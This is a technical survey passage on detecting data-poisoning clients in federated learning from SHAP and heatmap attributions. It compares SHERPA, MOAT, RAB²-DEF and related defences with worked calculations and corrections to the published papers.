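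| Data | Group scoring | Group decoding | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos, similar clients | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Small photos, skewed clients | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions, naturally different clients | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

A server that can choose the groups and observe many rounds can therefore still identify attackers despite secure aggregation. With skewed photo data, group scoring beat direct comparison, but the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.22 and 0.25, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A single attacker among clients with skewed data was harder to find, with an F1 score of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.36.

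The same inferences weaken the privacy of honest clients. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next. The server can then combine group sums from different rounds almost as if they came from a single round, and may be able to isolate one client. *Detect & Score* leaves open how to design groups that prevent this.

### Attributions that clients report themselves

Clients could instead compute the attributions and send only those. In *XAI FL-IDS* (2026), another intrusion-detection system, each client records SHAP values for its own predictions in every round, while the server explains the global model on a common test set. Researchers can use such records to track how feature importance changes at honest clients. But the records are weak evidence for detecting poisoning, because the server can't check them. An attacker can train a clean model and a poisoned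 one, report attributions from the clean model, and submit the poisoned one under secure aggregation. If the server can read the submitted model, it can compute the attributions itself and doesn't need the client's.

Self-reported attributions can mislead even when the client computes them correctly. The threat model in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global–Local Attribution Alignment* includes clients that add correctly labeled training examples designed to inflate the importance of chosen features.

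Reports from honest clients also mix the effects of the model with those of the client's data, as in the network-traffic study by Rumesh and colleagues. *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations* (Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, 2026) describes iFLASH, a system with the same weakness. All its clients explain the same global model, but each fills in "unknown" feature values from 32 to 40 of its own examples.

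Each iFLASH client also reports a score for the quality of its own explanation. In small federations, the most successful way of combining the explanations was to average only those from the quarter of clients with the best scores. This relies on clients reporting honestly, because in a federation of 12, three clients that falsely claim perfect scores could supply the entire result. The iFLASH paper leaves malicious clients to future work.

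They also acknowledge that attributions can reveal information about a client's data. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) addresses this risk by adding noise to the SHAP values after training, so the model's predictions don't change. The noise would make a detector less reliable, though, because the detector compares those SHAP values.

### Where the reference inputs come from

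A server that can read client models also needs inputs on which to explain them. Sandeepa and colleagues suggest using the data the service provider used to train the first version of the global model. If no trustworthy data exist, they propose generated examples, random values or zeros. They do not compare these options experimentally.

Clean held-out data are the natural first choice, because models from honest clients have learned to handle such inputs and should broadly agree on them. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the server's data and that they resemble the clients' data. If a hospital group tests every model on scans from one make of scanner, a hospital that uses another make may look suspicious for that reason alone.

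A server that uses synthetic data doesn't have to store real records, but the generator must reproduce the features that matter for the task. A generator trained on a small, narrow collection will give the server more examples of the same narrow kind. It may also leave artefacts that honest models react to differently.

Random inputs require no data. However, training on digits does little to constrain how a model responds to random pixels, so honest models may vary much more on them than on real images, and a threshold chosen on real images would not apply.

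A server that explains a model's output on a zero vector must use a nonzero baseline. If the input and baseline are both zero vectors, the model's output is the same for both, so every feature of every model gets an attribution of 0.

To compare rounds as well as clients, the server should also use the same reference inputs in every round, or a change of examples will look like a change in the models.

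### How many reference inputs

Sandeepa and colleagues measured how detection improved as they added inputs. They tested on digit images (MNIST) and on face photos (CelebA) that the model classified as male or female. In the face test, five of the ten clients were malicious. They give computing times only for the digit test.

| Data | Inputs | Detection accuracy | Poisoned clients caught | Honest clients flagged | Time |
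|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1 | 56.0% | 60% | 45.7% | – |
| Faces | 5 | 94.0% | 100% | 8.6% | – |
| Digits | 1 | 92.3% | 100% | 15.4% | 0.53 s |
| Digits | 2 | 99.3% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.21 s |
| Digits | 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.4% | 2.57 s |
| Digits | 10 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.4% | 5.13 s |

With one face image, the detector did little better than chance. With one digit image, it caught every poisoned client, and adding a second reduced false alarms but more than doubled the computing time. Going from five images to ten doubled the time again without improving the results.

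Much of the difference between the two tests comes from the number of classes. A digit image gives ten sets of attributions, one per class, and a face gives only two. If the server explains probabilities, the second set for a face is redundant because the probabilities of "male" and "female" add up to 1. A pixel that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so the two sets differ only in sign.

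The inputs should also cover the classes that an attacker might target. In another experiment, Sandeepa and colleagues had malicious clients label every training image as a 3. When they explained the resulting model on an image of a 3, the attributions looked much like an unpoisoned model's. On an image of a 6, the model predicted 3 and its attributions were scattered. A server whose only reference image was a 3 could have missed this attack. One input per class is a sensible minimum for detecting label flipping, but it does not guarantee that the server will detect a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the inputs.

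### The attribution method and its baseline

SHAP's gradient explainer averages the model's gradients at points between a baseline and the input. Its deep explainer passes the difference in output between the input and the baseline back through the network, layer by layer. Both are fast approximations that need access to the network's internals. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs but must run the model far more often.

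Sandeepa and colleagues compared the gradient and deep explainers on digits, with ten clients, half of them malicious, over 20 rounds. Detection accuracy was 90.5% with the gradient explainer and 92.0% with the deep explainer. Both caught 85% of the poisoned submissions, but the gradient explainer wrongly flagged 4% of honest submissions and the deep explainer 1%.

Five honest clients make 100 submissions over 20 rounds, so the gap between the explainers would amount to three false alarms in a single run, which is too few to justify preferring one. The experimental set-up seems to matter more, since the test with one reference digit caught every poisoned client but flagged 15.4% of the honest ones. An operator can reasonably choose the explainer that runs faster on its own model, provided it uses the same one throughout.

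The choice of baseline affects which pixels get credit. With a black baseline, every black pixel in a digit image gets an attribution of 0, because replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. The gaps on the left of a 3, which distinguish it from an 8, therefore get no credit. Using an average image as the baseline would give those gaps credit, but the server needs representative data to compute one.

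### Sign, size and class

The sign of an attribution shows whether a feature pushed the output up or down, and its size shows by how much. Many summaries keep only the size, which can hide an attack completely. In the linear model from the previous section, a client that reverses the sign of every label ends up with both weights reversed. Every attribution then changes sign but keeps its size, so a detector that uses absolute values cannot distinguish this model from one trained on the correct labels.

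In the same model, shares alone missed random label flipping, so a server should keep the signed shares and record the total separately.

Averaging attributions over classes hides label swaps. Suppose an honest model gives two pixels attributions of 0.6 and 0.1 for the digit 1, and 0.1 and 0.5 for the digit 7. An attacker who swaps the labels also swaps these attributions between the digits, but the pixels' averages over both digits stay at 0.35 and 0.30. SHERPA detects such swaps because it keeps the classes separate.

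The server must also choose whether to explain the probabilities or the raw class scores from which the network calculates them. Adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities. If that amount depends on the input, two models can make identical predictions but have different attributions for their raw scores. Explaining probabilities removes this source of false alarms.

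### Computing cost per round

On a server with one GPU, SHERPA took 16.0 seconds per round for 20 clients on the digits, or 0.80 seconds per client. On network traffic records, which have far fewer features, it took 0.065 seconds per client. Doubling the number of clients from 10 to 20 roughly doubled the time. If time keeps growing in proportion to the number of clients, 100 clients would take about 80 seconds per round on the digits and 6.5 seconds on the network records.

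Explanations take longer with more reference inputs. In the digit test, two inputs took 2.3 times as long as one, and ten took 9.8 times as long. The usual setting for digits was one input. If the figure of 80 seconds is for that setting, two inputs would take about three minutes and ten about 13 minutes. The server can split this work among several machines or explain each model as it arrives instead of waiting for the last one.

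KernelSHAP would be far slower on images. With 2,000 feature subsets and 100 background examples, it runs a model 200,000 times to explain one input, or 20 million times to explain that input for each of 100 clients' models. *XAI-SOH-FL* also uses 100 background examples and describes the overhead as negligible, but it explains one combined model instead of 100 separate ones.

Checking every participant in every round is clearly more practical for a few dozen hospitals than for thousands of phones. Google's older Gboard system trained a Japanese language model on 6,500 phones per round for 3,000 rounds, which took 38 days, or about 18 minutes per round. At 0.80 seconds per phone, computing attributions alone would add 87 minutes to each round on a single machine, though the time per phone would be different for a language model.

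A trained explainer could reduce the computation that explanations require. In *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability*, Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues have the clients jointly train a neural network that estimates SHAP values in a single pass. This network explains only the combined model, so each client model would need its own explainer. Malicious clients could also poison the explainer's joint training.

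The main choices compare as follows.

| Choice | In its favour | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each client's model | Can point to one client | The server can read every update |
| Explain only the combined model | Cheap, and works with secure aggregation | Averaging hides a single attacker |
| Explain sums over small groups | Keeps some privacy | Several attackers can implicate an honest client |
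| Let clients report attributions | No need to reveal models | Attackers can report false values |
| Real held-out inputs | Honest models should broadly agree | Unrepresentative data count against unusual clients |
| Synthetic inputs | No need to store real records | Artefacts cause false differences |
| Random inputs | No data needed | Honest models may disagree widely |
| Very few inputs | Fast | More false alarms, and some classes go unchecked |
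| Sizes without signs | Simpler to compare | Reversed labels go unnoticed |

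## Comparing clients within one round

A server that has explained every client's model on the same reference inputs can compare the clients within a single round. The server needs no history for this, so it can judge a client that joined today. The comparison also removes some of the changes that ordinary learning causes, because all the clients start the round from the same global model.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes an attacker that alternates between lowering the ordinary training loss and pursuing its own goal to avoid notice. Several methods produced visual explanations of the honest and malicious models that were almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Later detectors compare attributions numerically, but their designers have mostly tested them on cruder attacks.

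### Z-scores and trained classifiers

MOAT, which Manna, Kasyap and Tripathy published in 2021, computes SHAP values for each client's model and converts them to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each value is from the mean of all the clients. It treats clients beyond a threshold, ε, as attackers. Sandeepa and colleagues object that ε is hard to choose in advance and can vary greatly with the dataset.

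Another difficulty is that z-scores can fail to reflect how much malicious models differ from honest ones. Suppose all honest models give a pixel the attribution a, all malicious models give it b, and attackers make up a share p of the clients. The mean is then a + p(b − a), and the standard deviation is |b − a| √(p(1 − p)). The difference b − a cancels, so the absolute z-score is √((1 − p)/p) for attackers and √(p/(1 − p)) for honest clients.

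| Attackers among ten clients | Attackers' z-score | Honest clients' z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A huge manipulation gets the same z-score as a slight one because the standard deviation grows with the manipulation. With a threshold of 1.5, the server catches the attackers when there are one or three, catches none when there are five, and flags the two honest clients when there are eight. Real honest clients also differ from each other, so the results would be less clear-cut, but a group of attackers could still hide this way.

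Khuu, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Data poisoning detection in federated learning*, feed SHAP values to support vector machines instead. A support vector machine learns a boundary between two labelled groups of examples, placed as far as possible from both. They report that this method effectively separates malicious clients from honest ones, and that a few attackers can do considerable damage in a single round.

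A trained boundary doesn't require an honest majority, and the server can apply it to a single client. But someone must supply labelled examples of malicious models, which in practice means simulating attacks, and the boundary may misclassify a new kind of attack. The boundary is also fixed, so if learning shifts every client's attributions between round 5 and round 50, they all move relative to it, whereas a comparison between clients would show no change.

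*SecureDML* (Archa and Kartheeban, 2026) finds suspicious updates with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, which reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. It uses SHAP only to explain the resulting model's predictions, so it is not an explanation-based detector.

### How SHERPA scores a client

SHERPA replaces the threshold on individual values with clustering. The server first computes one attribution vector for each client, class and reference input. With ten clients, ten digits and one reference image, this gives 100 vectors of 784 values each. The digit model outputs log probabilities, so even a class with a very low predicted probability can have sizeable attributions.

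The server then groups the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and marks isolated points as outliers. It does not need to know the number of clusters beforehand. The distance it uses between vectors a and b is

max { core(a), core(b), d(a, b) }

where d is the ordinary distance and the core distance of a vector is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose k is 5, and one vector's nearest neighbour is at distance 1 but its fifth nearest at distance 3. HDBSCAN treats the vector and its nearest neighbour as at least 3 apart. A vector that sits near the edge of a cluster, without many neighbours of its own, therefore becomes easier to separate.

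The clients' vectors for the digit 0 should form one cluster, those for the digit 1 another, and so on. The printed algorithm scores the clients as follows.

1. If every vector in a cluster belongs to the same class, nobody gets a point.
2. If a cluster contains more than one class, every vector in it adds one point to its client's suspicion score. HDBSCAN gives all outliers the same label, so the algorithm treats them as one more cluster.
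3. The server removes clients whose score S reaches the average score for the round.
4. It multiplies the weight of each remaining client by 1 − S / (C × r), where C is the number of classes and r the number of reference inputs.

A client with two points out of a possible ten keeps 80% of its weight. The printed formula does not rescale the weights afterwards. If the server removes three of ten equally weighted clients, the other seven weights add up to 0.7, and a parameter on which those seven clients agree shrinks by 30%. An implementation should divide each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights.

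### Swapped labels and random labels

Suppose three of ten clients swap the labels 1 and 7, and the server uses one reference image. The attackers' output for 7 then behaves like everyone else's output for 1, and vice versa. One cluster contains seven honest vectors for 1 and three malicious vectors for 7, and another contains seven honest vectors for 7 and three malicious vectors for 1. Because both clusters have mixed labels, every vector in them earns a point. The other eight clusters each contain a single label and add no points. All ten clients, honest and malicious, finish with two points, so the average is also two.

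Under the pseudocode, the server removes clients whose score is greater than or equal to the average, which here means all of them. Under the paper's prose, it removes only clients whose score exceeds the average, so here it removes none. Every client then keeps 80% of its weight, and after rescaling the result is the same as plain averaging. The prose is probably closer to the intended rule, because the pseudocode would also remove every client in any round where all the scores were zero. The server fails to stop the swap under either version.

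Sandeepa and colleagues plot this example with three poisoned clients in ten, and their plot agrees with the calculation. The clusters for 1 and 7 each contain both labels. They highlight the three attackers, but they already knew which clients those were. Treating classes separately lets SHERPA show the swap, but not which clients made it.

Released code might show how the working system breaks ties, but the paper links to none, and the deposit that Sandeepa and colleagues made public in May 2024 contains only a PDF of the paper.

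Now suppose the three attackers give all their images random labels. In a second plot of ten clients, Sandeepa and colleagues found that the random poisoners' vectors for all the digits fell into one separate cluster. Those 30 vectors have ten different labels, so each attacker gets ten points. The honest clients' clean clusters give no points. The average is three points per client, and the server removes exactly the three attackers, however it breaks ties.

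The explanation in the paper starts from the condition that two honest clients' vectors for the same class fall in the same cluster, but the algorithm checks the converse, that vectors in the same cluster belong to the same class. A server could implement the original condition by counting, for each client and class, how many other clients have their vector in a different cluster. With the 1–7 swap, each attacker disagrees with seven honest clients on two classes, for a score of 14. Each honest client disagrees with three attackers on two classes, for a score of 6. The average is 8.4, so now only the attackers score above it.

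The table compares the two scoring rules for ten clients and one reference image, assuming the ideal clusters described above. In the third row, the attackers all alter class 7 in the same way, and their vectors for that class form a separate cluster.

| Attack | Attackers | Printed rule: attacker / honest / average | Counting disagreements: attacker / honest / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 7 | 3 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 8.4 |
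| Random labels | 3 | 10 / 0 / 3 | 70 / 30 / 42 |
| Same change to class 7 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 3 / 4.2 |
| Swap 1 and 7 | 8 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 16 / 6.4 |
| Random labels | 8 | 10 / 0 / 8 | 20 / 80 / 32 |

Counting disagreements identifies the attackers in all three cases where they are a minority, but wrongly flags the honest clients in both cases where they are not. The printed rule can handle a majority of random poisoners because it penalises contradictory labels rather than being in the minority. For the same reason, it misses attackers who all make the same consistent change. In the third row, their cluster contains only 7s, so it counts as clean.

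The result with eight random poisoners also requires HDBSCAN to accept a cluster of two vectors, since only two honest clients remain. With the usual software default of at least five vectors per cluster, all the honest vectors would become outliers with mixed labels, and every client would score ten. Sandeepa and colleagues criticise MOAT for relying on an arbitrary threshold, but their own method depends similarly on the minimum cluster size, which they don't state.

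### SHERPA's detection results

For the main experiment, Sandeepa and colleagues simulated 20 clients for 20 rounds, ten of which poisoned their data with random labels. The server had one random reference image for each of the two image datasets and ten reference records for each of the two network datasets. The network models had only two classes, normal traffic and one type of flooding attack.

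| Dataset | Attackers caught | Honest clients cleared | Accuracy without attackers | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with SHERPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 90% | 100% | 87.5% | 76.9% | 87.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion) | 92% | 94% | 71.4% | 66.6% | 70.8% |
| Network traffic (NSL-KDD) | 98% | 75.6% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 5G traffic (5G-NIDD) | 86% | 83.6% | 99.4% | 92.6% | 98.9% |

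SHERPA restored most of the lost accuracy on every dataset, but on NSL-KDD it also flagged nearly a quarter of the honest clients. Flagging them barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that their data added little to what the other clients had. Flagging a client that holds the only examples of a rare disease could do much more harm.

Sandeepa and colleagues do not say how they divided the data among the clients. If they divided it at random, their honest clients were nearly interchangeable, which is the easiest case for any comparison between clients. With skewed data, the scoring rule could mistake an honest client for a random poisoner. For example, a client that holds no images of the digits 5 to 9 learns to suppress those five outputs whatever the image. If the five resulting vectors form a cluster or become outliers, the client gets five points. If the other nine clients score zero,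 the average is 0.5, and the server removes the client with five points.

The SHERPA paper also doesn't report how many clients the method flags when all are honest. For its federations without attackers, it gives only the global model's accuracy and the computing time.

The digit model's accuracy of 87.5% is also low. Convolutional networks of this size routinely classify more than 98% of these digits correctly, so the tested models were probably still early in training. The results may not carry over to a well-trained model, because an attack and ordinary learning would both affect it differently than they affect a model early in training.

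The two-class design may explain some of the false alarms on network data. Suppose an honest linear model has a baseline of zero and scores a record as "attack" by x₁ + 2x₂ and as "normal" by the negative of that sum. For the record (1, 1), the attributions are (1, 2) for "attack" and (−1, −2) for "normal". For the record (−1, −1), they are swapped. SHERPA clusters the vectors from all reference inputs together, so each of the two clusters contains both labels, and every honest client gets four points. Small chance differences then determine which clients end up above the average. Clustering the vectors for each reference record separately would avoid this.

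Detection got worse with more clients on this kind of data. With half the clients poisoned, SHERPA caught 98% of attackers on NSL-KDD with 20 clients, 92% with 50 and 88% with 100. In a typical round with 100 clients, it missed about six of the 50 attackers and flagged about 12 of the 50 honest clients.

### SHERPA against older defences

Sandeepa and colleagues also compared SHERPA with the defences Multi-Krum, MOAT and FoolsGold on the digits, again with 20 clients. FoolsGold weights each client by a reputation based on the cosine similarity of its past updates. Each cell in the table gives the share of attackers caught, followed by the share of honest clients flagged.

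| Defence | 10% attackers | 30% attackers | 50% attackers | 80% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 80% / 3% | 53% / 20% | 55% / 45% | 75% / 100% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 0% | 20% / 3% | 30% / 6% | 76% / 15% |
| MOAT | 40% / 30% | 27% / 23% | 44% / 58% | 70% / 50% |
| SHERPA | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

One figure in this section corrects an error in the paper. At the highest level of attack, the paper reports that FoolsGold flagged 3% of honest clients and cleared 17%. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 20%, which is the honest clients' share of the federation, so the paper evidently divided by the total number of clients. As shares of the honest clients, the figures are 15% and 85%, which also match the overall accuracy the paper reports.

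Multi-Krum seems to have been given the number of attackers, since it removed about that many clients at every level. In the last column, it removed 12 of the 16 attackers and all four honest clients, because it measured distance from the majority and most clients were attackers.

MOAT's results at 50% are worse than chance, which fits the calculation above, where the two groups' z-scores are equal at that point. But Sandeepa and colleagues do not give the ε they used, and MOAT's designers built it against targeted poisoning, so a different threshold or attack might have given a better result.

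SHERPA's own figures also vary without explanation. With half of 20 clients poisoned, it caught every attacker on the digits in this comparison but 90% of them in the main experiment, so the perfect scores with up to 50% of clients poisoned are a best case. The score at 80% is plausible if the attackers used random labels, for the reason given in the worked example, but there would be no such protection if they coordinated their label swaps.

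None of the published detection rates is for label swapping. Sandeepa and colleagues give a numerical result for only one targeted attack, which is an attack on privacy. In it, three of ten clients relabelled face photos of people with black hair as "male", so that honest clients who held such photos would visibly correct the global model. A second model, trained to detect these corrections, was 85.2% accurate with the poisoners present and 31.6% accurate without them.

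The lower figure comes with a precision of 0.16, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.24. A model that always gives the same answer, and is right 31.6% of the time, gets these scores when they are averaged over the two possible answers. Removing the poisoners therefore left the privacy attack with no information. The experiment shows the benefit of removing them, but Sandeepa and colleagues give no figure for how reliably SHERPA found them.

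SHERPA uses only the current round's scores, so attackers gain little by pausing. On the face photos, Sandeepa and colleagues compared continuous poisoning with poisoning that skipped two rounds at a time, and SHERPA defended against both. Pausing also weakened the attack, since honest clients repaired part of the damage in between.

### An outside test with swapped labels

*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested SHERPA against label swapping, an attack missing from SHERPA's own tables. Ten clients trained on small photos (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on news articles, with moderately skewed data (a Dirichlet setting of 0.5). Between two and eight of them swapped a pair of labels. SHERPA let through more of the attack than any other defence in the comparison, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The attack's success rose sharply against all of these defences once more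 than half the clients were malicious.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that SHAP's sampling may have missed important features. The tie in the worked example offers a simpler explanation. If a swap gives every client about the same score and the data is skewed, chance differences in clustering determine which clients are above average, and the server removes honest clients about as often as attackers. Their paper does not give the number of reference inputs or the rule for ties in their version of SHERPA, so the cause remains uncertain.

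The whole comparison also warrants caution. FedLAD, the defence that came out best, keeps only models that are not linear combinations of the others. The network for news articles has about 6 million parameters, and ten separately trained models are almost never exact combinations of one another at that size. FedLAD as described should therefore keep all ten, including the attackers' models, and average them. Either the code differs from the description, or plain averaging beat five defences.

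### Detectors based on heatmaps

For image models, the server can compare heatmaps instead of SHAP values. *Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* (2025) makes a Grad-CAM heatmap for every client and class, then clusters the heatmaps one class at a time. It uses DBSCAN, a predecessor of HDBSCAN that counts how many neighbours a point has within a fixed radius. The paper reports accurate detection of label flipping on the digit and clothing images, even when attackers made up a substantial part of the federation.

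Comparing heatmaps one class at a time avoids SHERPA's tie. In the 1–7 swap, the server would compare the ten clients' heatmaps for class 1, and the three attackers' maps should fall outside the group formed by the other seven. The same would happen for class 7. This is close to counting disagreements, and it again depends on most clients being honest. When half the clients swap labels, clustering gives two groups of five and doesn't show which to trust. The server would need other evidence, such as a few images whose correct labels it knows. But with those images, it could detect this particular attack just by checking each client model's predictions on a 1 and a 7.

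The right radius for DBSCAN also depends on the data. If it's too small, DBSCAN marks honest clients with unusual handwriting in their images as outliers, and if it's too large, the attackers end up in the main group.

In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks*, Zheng combines an autoencoder with heatmaps from LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM. The system, LayerCAM-AE, flags a client only if its heatmaps look suspicious over several rounds, which reduces false alarms from a single odd result. On photos of house numbers (SVHN) and on CIFAR-100, it caught every attacker and flagged no honest client, both when clients had similar data and when their data was skewed. Zheng has released the code, so other researchers can check whether these results hold for a different attack or more strongly skewed data.

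### What the comparison removes

The two-feature model of ordinary training can be used to calculate how much of the effect of learning disappears when clients are compared within one round. If all clients train for the same time on data that follow the same rule, they return the same weights. Their attributions may differ greatly from those of the previous round, but they agree with one another, so the comparison raises no alarm. The effect of concept drift also disappears if the drift reaches every client at once.

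Comparing clients within one round does not cancel differences in their pace of training. In the earlier example, the two honest clients train for times 10 and 5 in each round because one has half the other's examples. After the first round, the second feature's importance is 0.63 in one model and 0.39 in the other, a gap of 0.24. The server averages the two models, giving the larger client twice the weight, and both clients start the next round from the result. They then have 45% of the original distance left to cover, so the gap shrinks to 45% of its previous size, as it does in every later round.

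Next, suppose two clients both train for time 10, but the second feature has 60% as much effect in one client's population as in the other's. Both start from the same weights, and each covers 63% of the distance to its own target. The targets are 0.4 apart, so after training the clients' weights on that feature differ by 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.25. This gap is the same in every round because it doesn't depend on the starting weights.

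| Round | Gap from different pace | Gap from different data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The earlier label flipper's targets are also 60% of the honest values, and if it trains for time 10, its gap in the second feature is again 0.25 in every round. In round 1, a slower honest client therefore has almost as large a gap in this feature as the attacker, but by round 4 the honest client's gap is less than a tenth of the attacker's. A server can reduce this early confusion by having all clients take the same number of training steps.

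Waiting does not help when clients differ in their data. If both features really have 60% of the usual effect in an honest client's population, that client returns exactly the same weights as the label flipper. Comparing the two models' attributions on shared reference inputs therefore cannot separate them. The same limit applies to *RAB²-DEF*, which aims to spare clients with skewed data.

The cancellation can also hide damage from earlier rounds. If poisoned updates entered the average in those rounds, every client now starts from a damaged global model. Any damage the honest clients don't repair in their own training is common to all of them, so a comparison within the round cancels it along with the effects of learning.

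## Telling an unusual honest client from an attacker

The honest client whose weights matched the label flipper's had data that followed a different rule from everyone else's. Many clients with skewed data are easier to tell from attackers because their data follow the same rule as everyone else's, and they just hold an unusual selection of examples, such as only half of the digits. A detector should be able to keep these clients, though older filters often removed them.

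### Filters that rank clients by accuracy

Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed a filter called DDaBA. The server measures each submitted model's accuracy on labelled validation images and how far that accuracy falls below the best model's. It removes clients whose gap is more than about three times the average gap.

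Suppose a client has only images of the digits 0 to 4, and after local training its model no longer recognises the other digits. The model is nearly perfect on the client's own images but scores about 50% on a balanced validation set. A poisoned model that misreads half the digits also scores about 50%, so the server treats the two clients alike.

In 2020, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues counted removing unusual clients as an advantage. With five attackers among 30 clients, DDaBA reached 85.0% accuracy on small photos (CIFAR-10), while plain averaging reached 83.6% with no attackers. They credited the gain to removing "poor" clients, by which they meant clients with low-quality models. But the validation images came from the same pool as the test images, so the filter favoured clients whose data resembled the test data. The accuracy figure can't measure what the global model lost by no longer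 learning from the unusual data.

Other kinds of filter have similar trouble. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) note that when clients hold different mixes of labels, defences often remove honest outliers and let carefully made malicious updates through.

### How RAB²-DEF scores a client

RAB²-DEF keeps DDaBA's cut-off and weighting but ranks clients by their explanations instead of their accuracy. *Defense Strategy against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Machine Learning* (Rodriguez-Barroso, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024) presented an intermediate version, XI-DDaBA, which defended only against Byzantine attacks. RAB²-DEF also defends against backdoor attacks. Each round of RAB²-DEF has four steps.

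1. The server computes a local linear explanation for every client's model on every validation image. For images, this usually means hiding different combinations of regions, recording the class probabilities, and fitting a linear model that predicts the probabilities from the visible regions. The coefficients form a matrix with one importance score per region and class.
2. For each image, the server calculates the cosine similarity between each client's matrix and every other client's. A client's score is its average similarity over all images and all other clients.
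3. The server ranks the clients by score and calculates each one's gap from the highest score.
4. Clients with a gap beyond the cut-off get a weight of zero. Clients very close to the top get twice the weight of the others that remain.

Unlike DDaBA, this procedure doesn't need labels for the validation images, but it takes a great deal of computing. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues set aside 8,000 validation digits, so a server that used all of them would have to compute 240,000 explanations in a round with 30 clients.

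In a small example, one image has three regions. The first two lie on the strokes of a digit, and the third is an empty corner. Five clients' models give the regions these attributions for the correct class.

| Client | Attributions | Average similarity | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | (4, 3, 0) | 0.752 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B, ordinary | (3, 4, 0) | 0.703 | 0.049 | 1/6 |
| C, ordinary | (4, 4, 0) | 0.738 | 0.015 | 1/3 |
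| D, skewed data | (5, 1, 0) | 0.668 | 0.084 | 1/6 |
| E, attacker | (1, 0, 5) | 0.151 | 0.601 | 0 |

The similarity between A and B, for instance, is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The average gap is 0.150, which puts the cut-off at 0.454, and only E's gap exceeds it. D's model relies too heavily on one stroke, but it still bases its predictions on the digit, and D gets the same weight as B.

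These weights correct a misprint in both papers, which give the top clients' combined share as 2T / (2T − R). T is the number of top clients and R is the number of other clients that remain. Both are 2 here, so the formula would give the top two clients 200% of the weight and B and D together −100%. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the top two clients two thirds of the weight, so each has twice the weight of B or D, as intended.

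### The test on skewed-data clients

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested the distinction directly by counting how many attackers and how many clients with skewed data each filter removed per round. They used digits sorted by writer (Fed-EMNIST), clothing images and small photos. Each round apparently had five attackers.

| Attack and data | Attackers removed, DDaBA | Attackers removed, RAB²-DEF | Skewed-data clients removed, DDaBA | Skewed-data clients removed, RAB²-DEF |
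|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, digits | 4.92 | 4.43 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Label flipping, clothing | 4.87 | 4.95 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Label flipping, photos | 4.92 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| Random weights, digits | 4.96 | 4.88 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Random weights, clothing | 4.96 | 4.89 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Random weights, photos | 4.96 | 4.96 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Backdoor, digits | 3.83 | 4.65 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Backdoor, clothing | 3.52 | 4.35 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
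| Backdoor, photos | 3.39 | 4.18 | 1.72 | 0.31 |

RAB²-DEF kept far more clients with skewed data than DDaBA did in every test. Because the two filters differ only in how they rank clients, this is good evidence that explanations carry information that accuracy doesn't. However, RAB²-DEF removed fewer attackers in three of the nine tests. The difference was largest with label flipping on the digits, where RAB²-DEF missed 0.57 attackers per round and DDaBA missed 0.08.

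The difficulty of the test depends on how the researchers created the skewed-data clients, which the paper doesn't describe. It defines them as clients with skewed features or labels. But in the earlier DDaBA experiments, every client in the clothing and photo datasets received images from only a few classes, so all of them had skewed labels. If the later experiments used the same split, something else must have distinguished the "poor" clients. If the researchers picked them for their low accuracy, an accuracy filter was bound to penalize them.

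The paper also omits the number of skewed-data clients. DDaBA removed at most five in one round, which Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe as all of them, so there were probably five. If so, RAB²-DEF removed 2.4% of them per round in the first row of the table, and DDaBA removed 18.6%. These figures aren't full false-positive rates because the results don't count the ordinary honest clients each filter removed.

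### What a removed client loses

In a second comparison, skewed-data clients ended up with models that were 97.9% accurate with RAB²-DEF and 84.3% accurate with DDaBA under label flipping on the digits. A client that a filter removed kept the model it had trained alone, while the others received the global model.

The lower figure can't be an average over all skewed-data clients. In the random-weights test on the digits, DDaBA removed an average of 0.25 of these clients per round. There were at least five, so it removed at most 5% of them. With a global model that was 96.5% accurate, the average would have been about 92% even if the removed clients had scored zero, but the paper reports 83.4%. The DDaBA figures therefore seem to describe mainly clients that the filter had removed. They are useful for showing how much worse a client does alone, but they overstate the average harm that DDaBA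 did.

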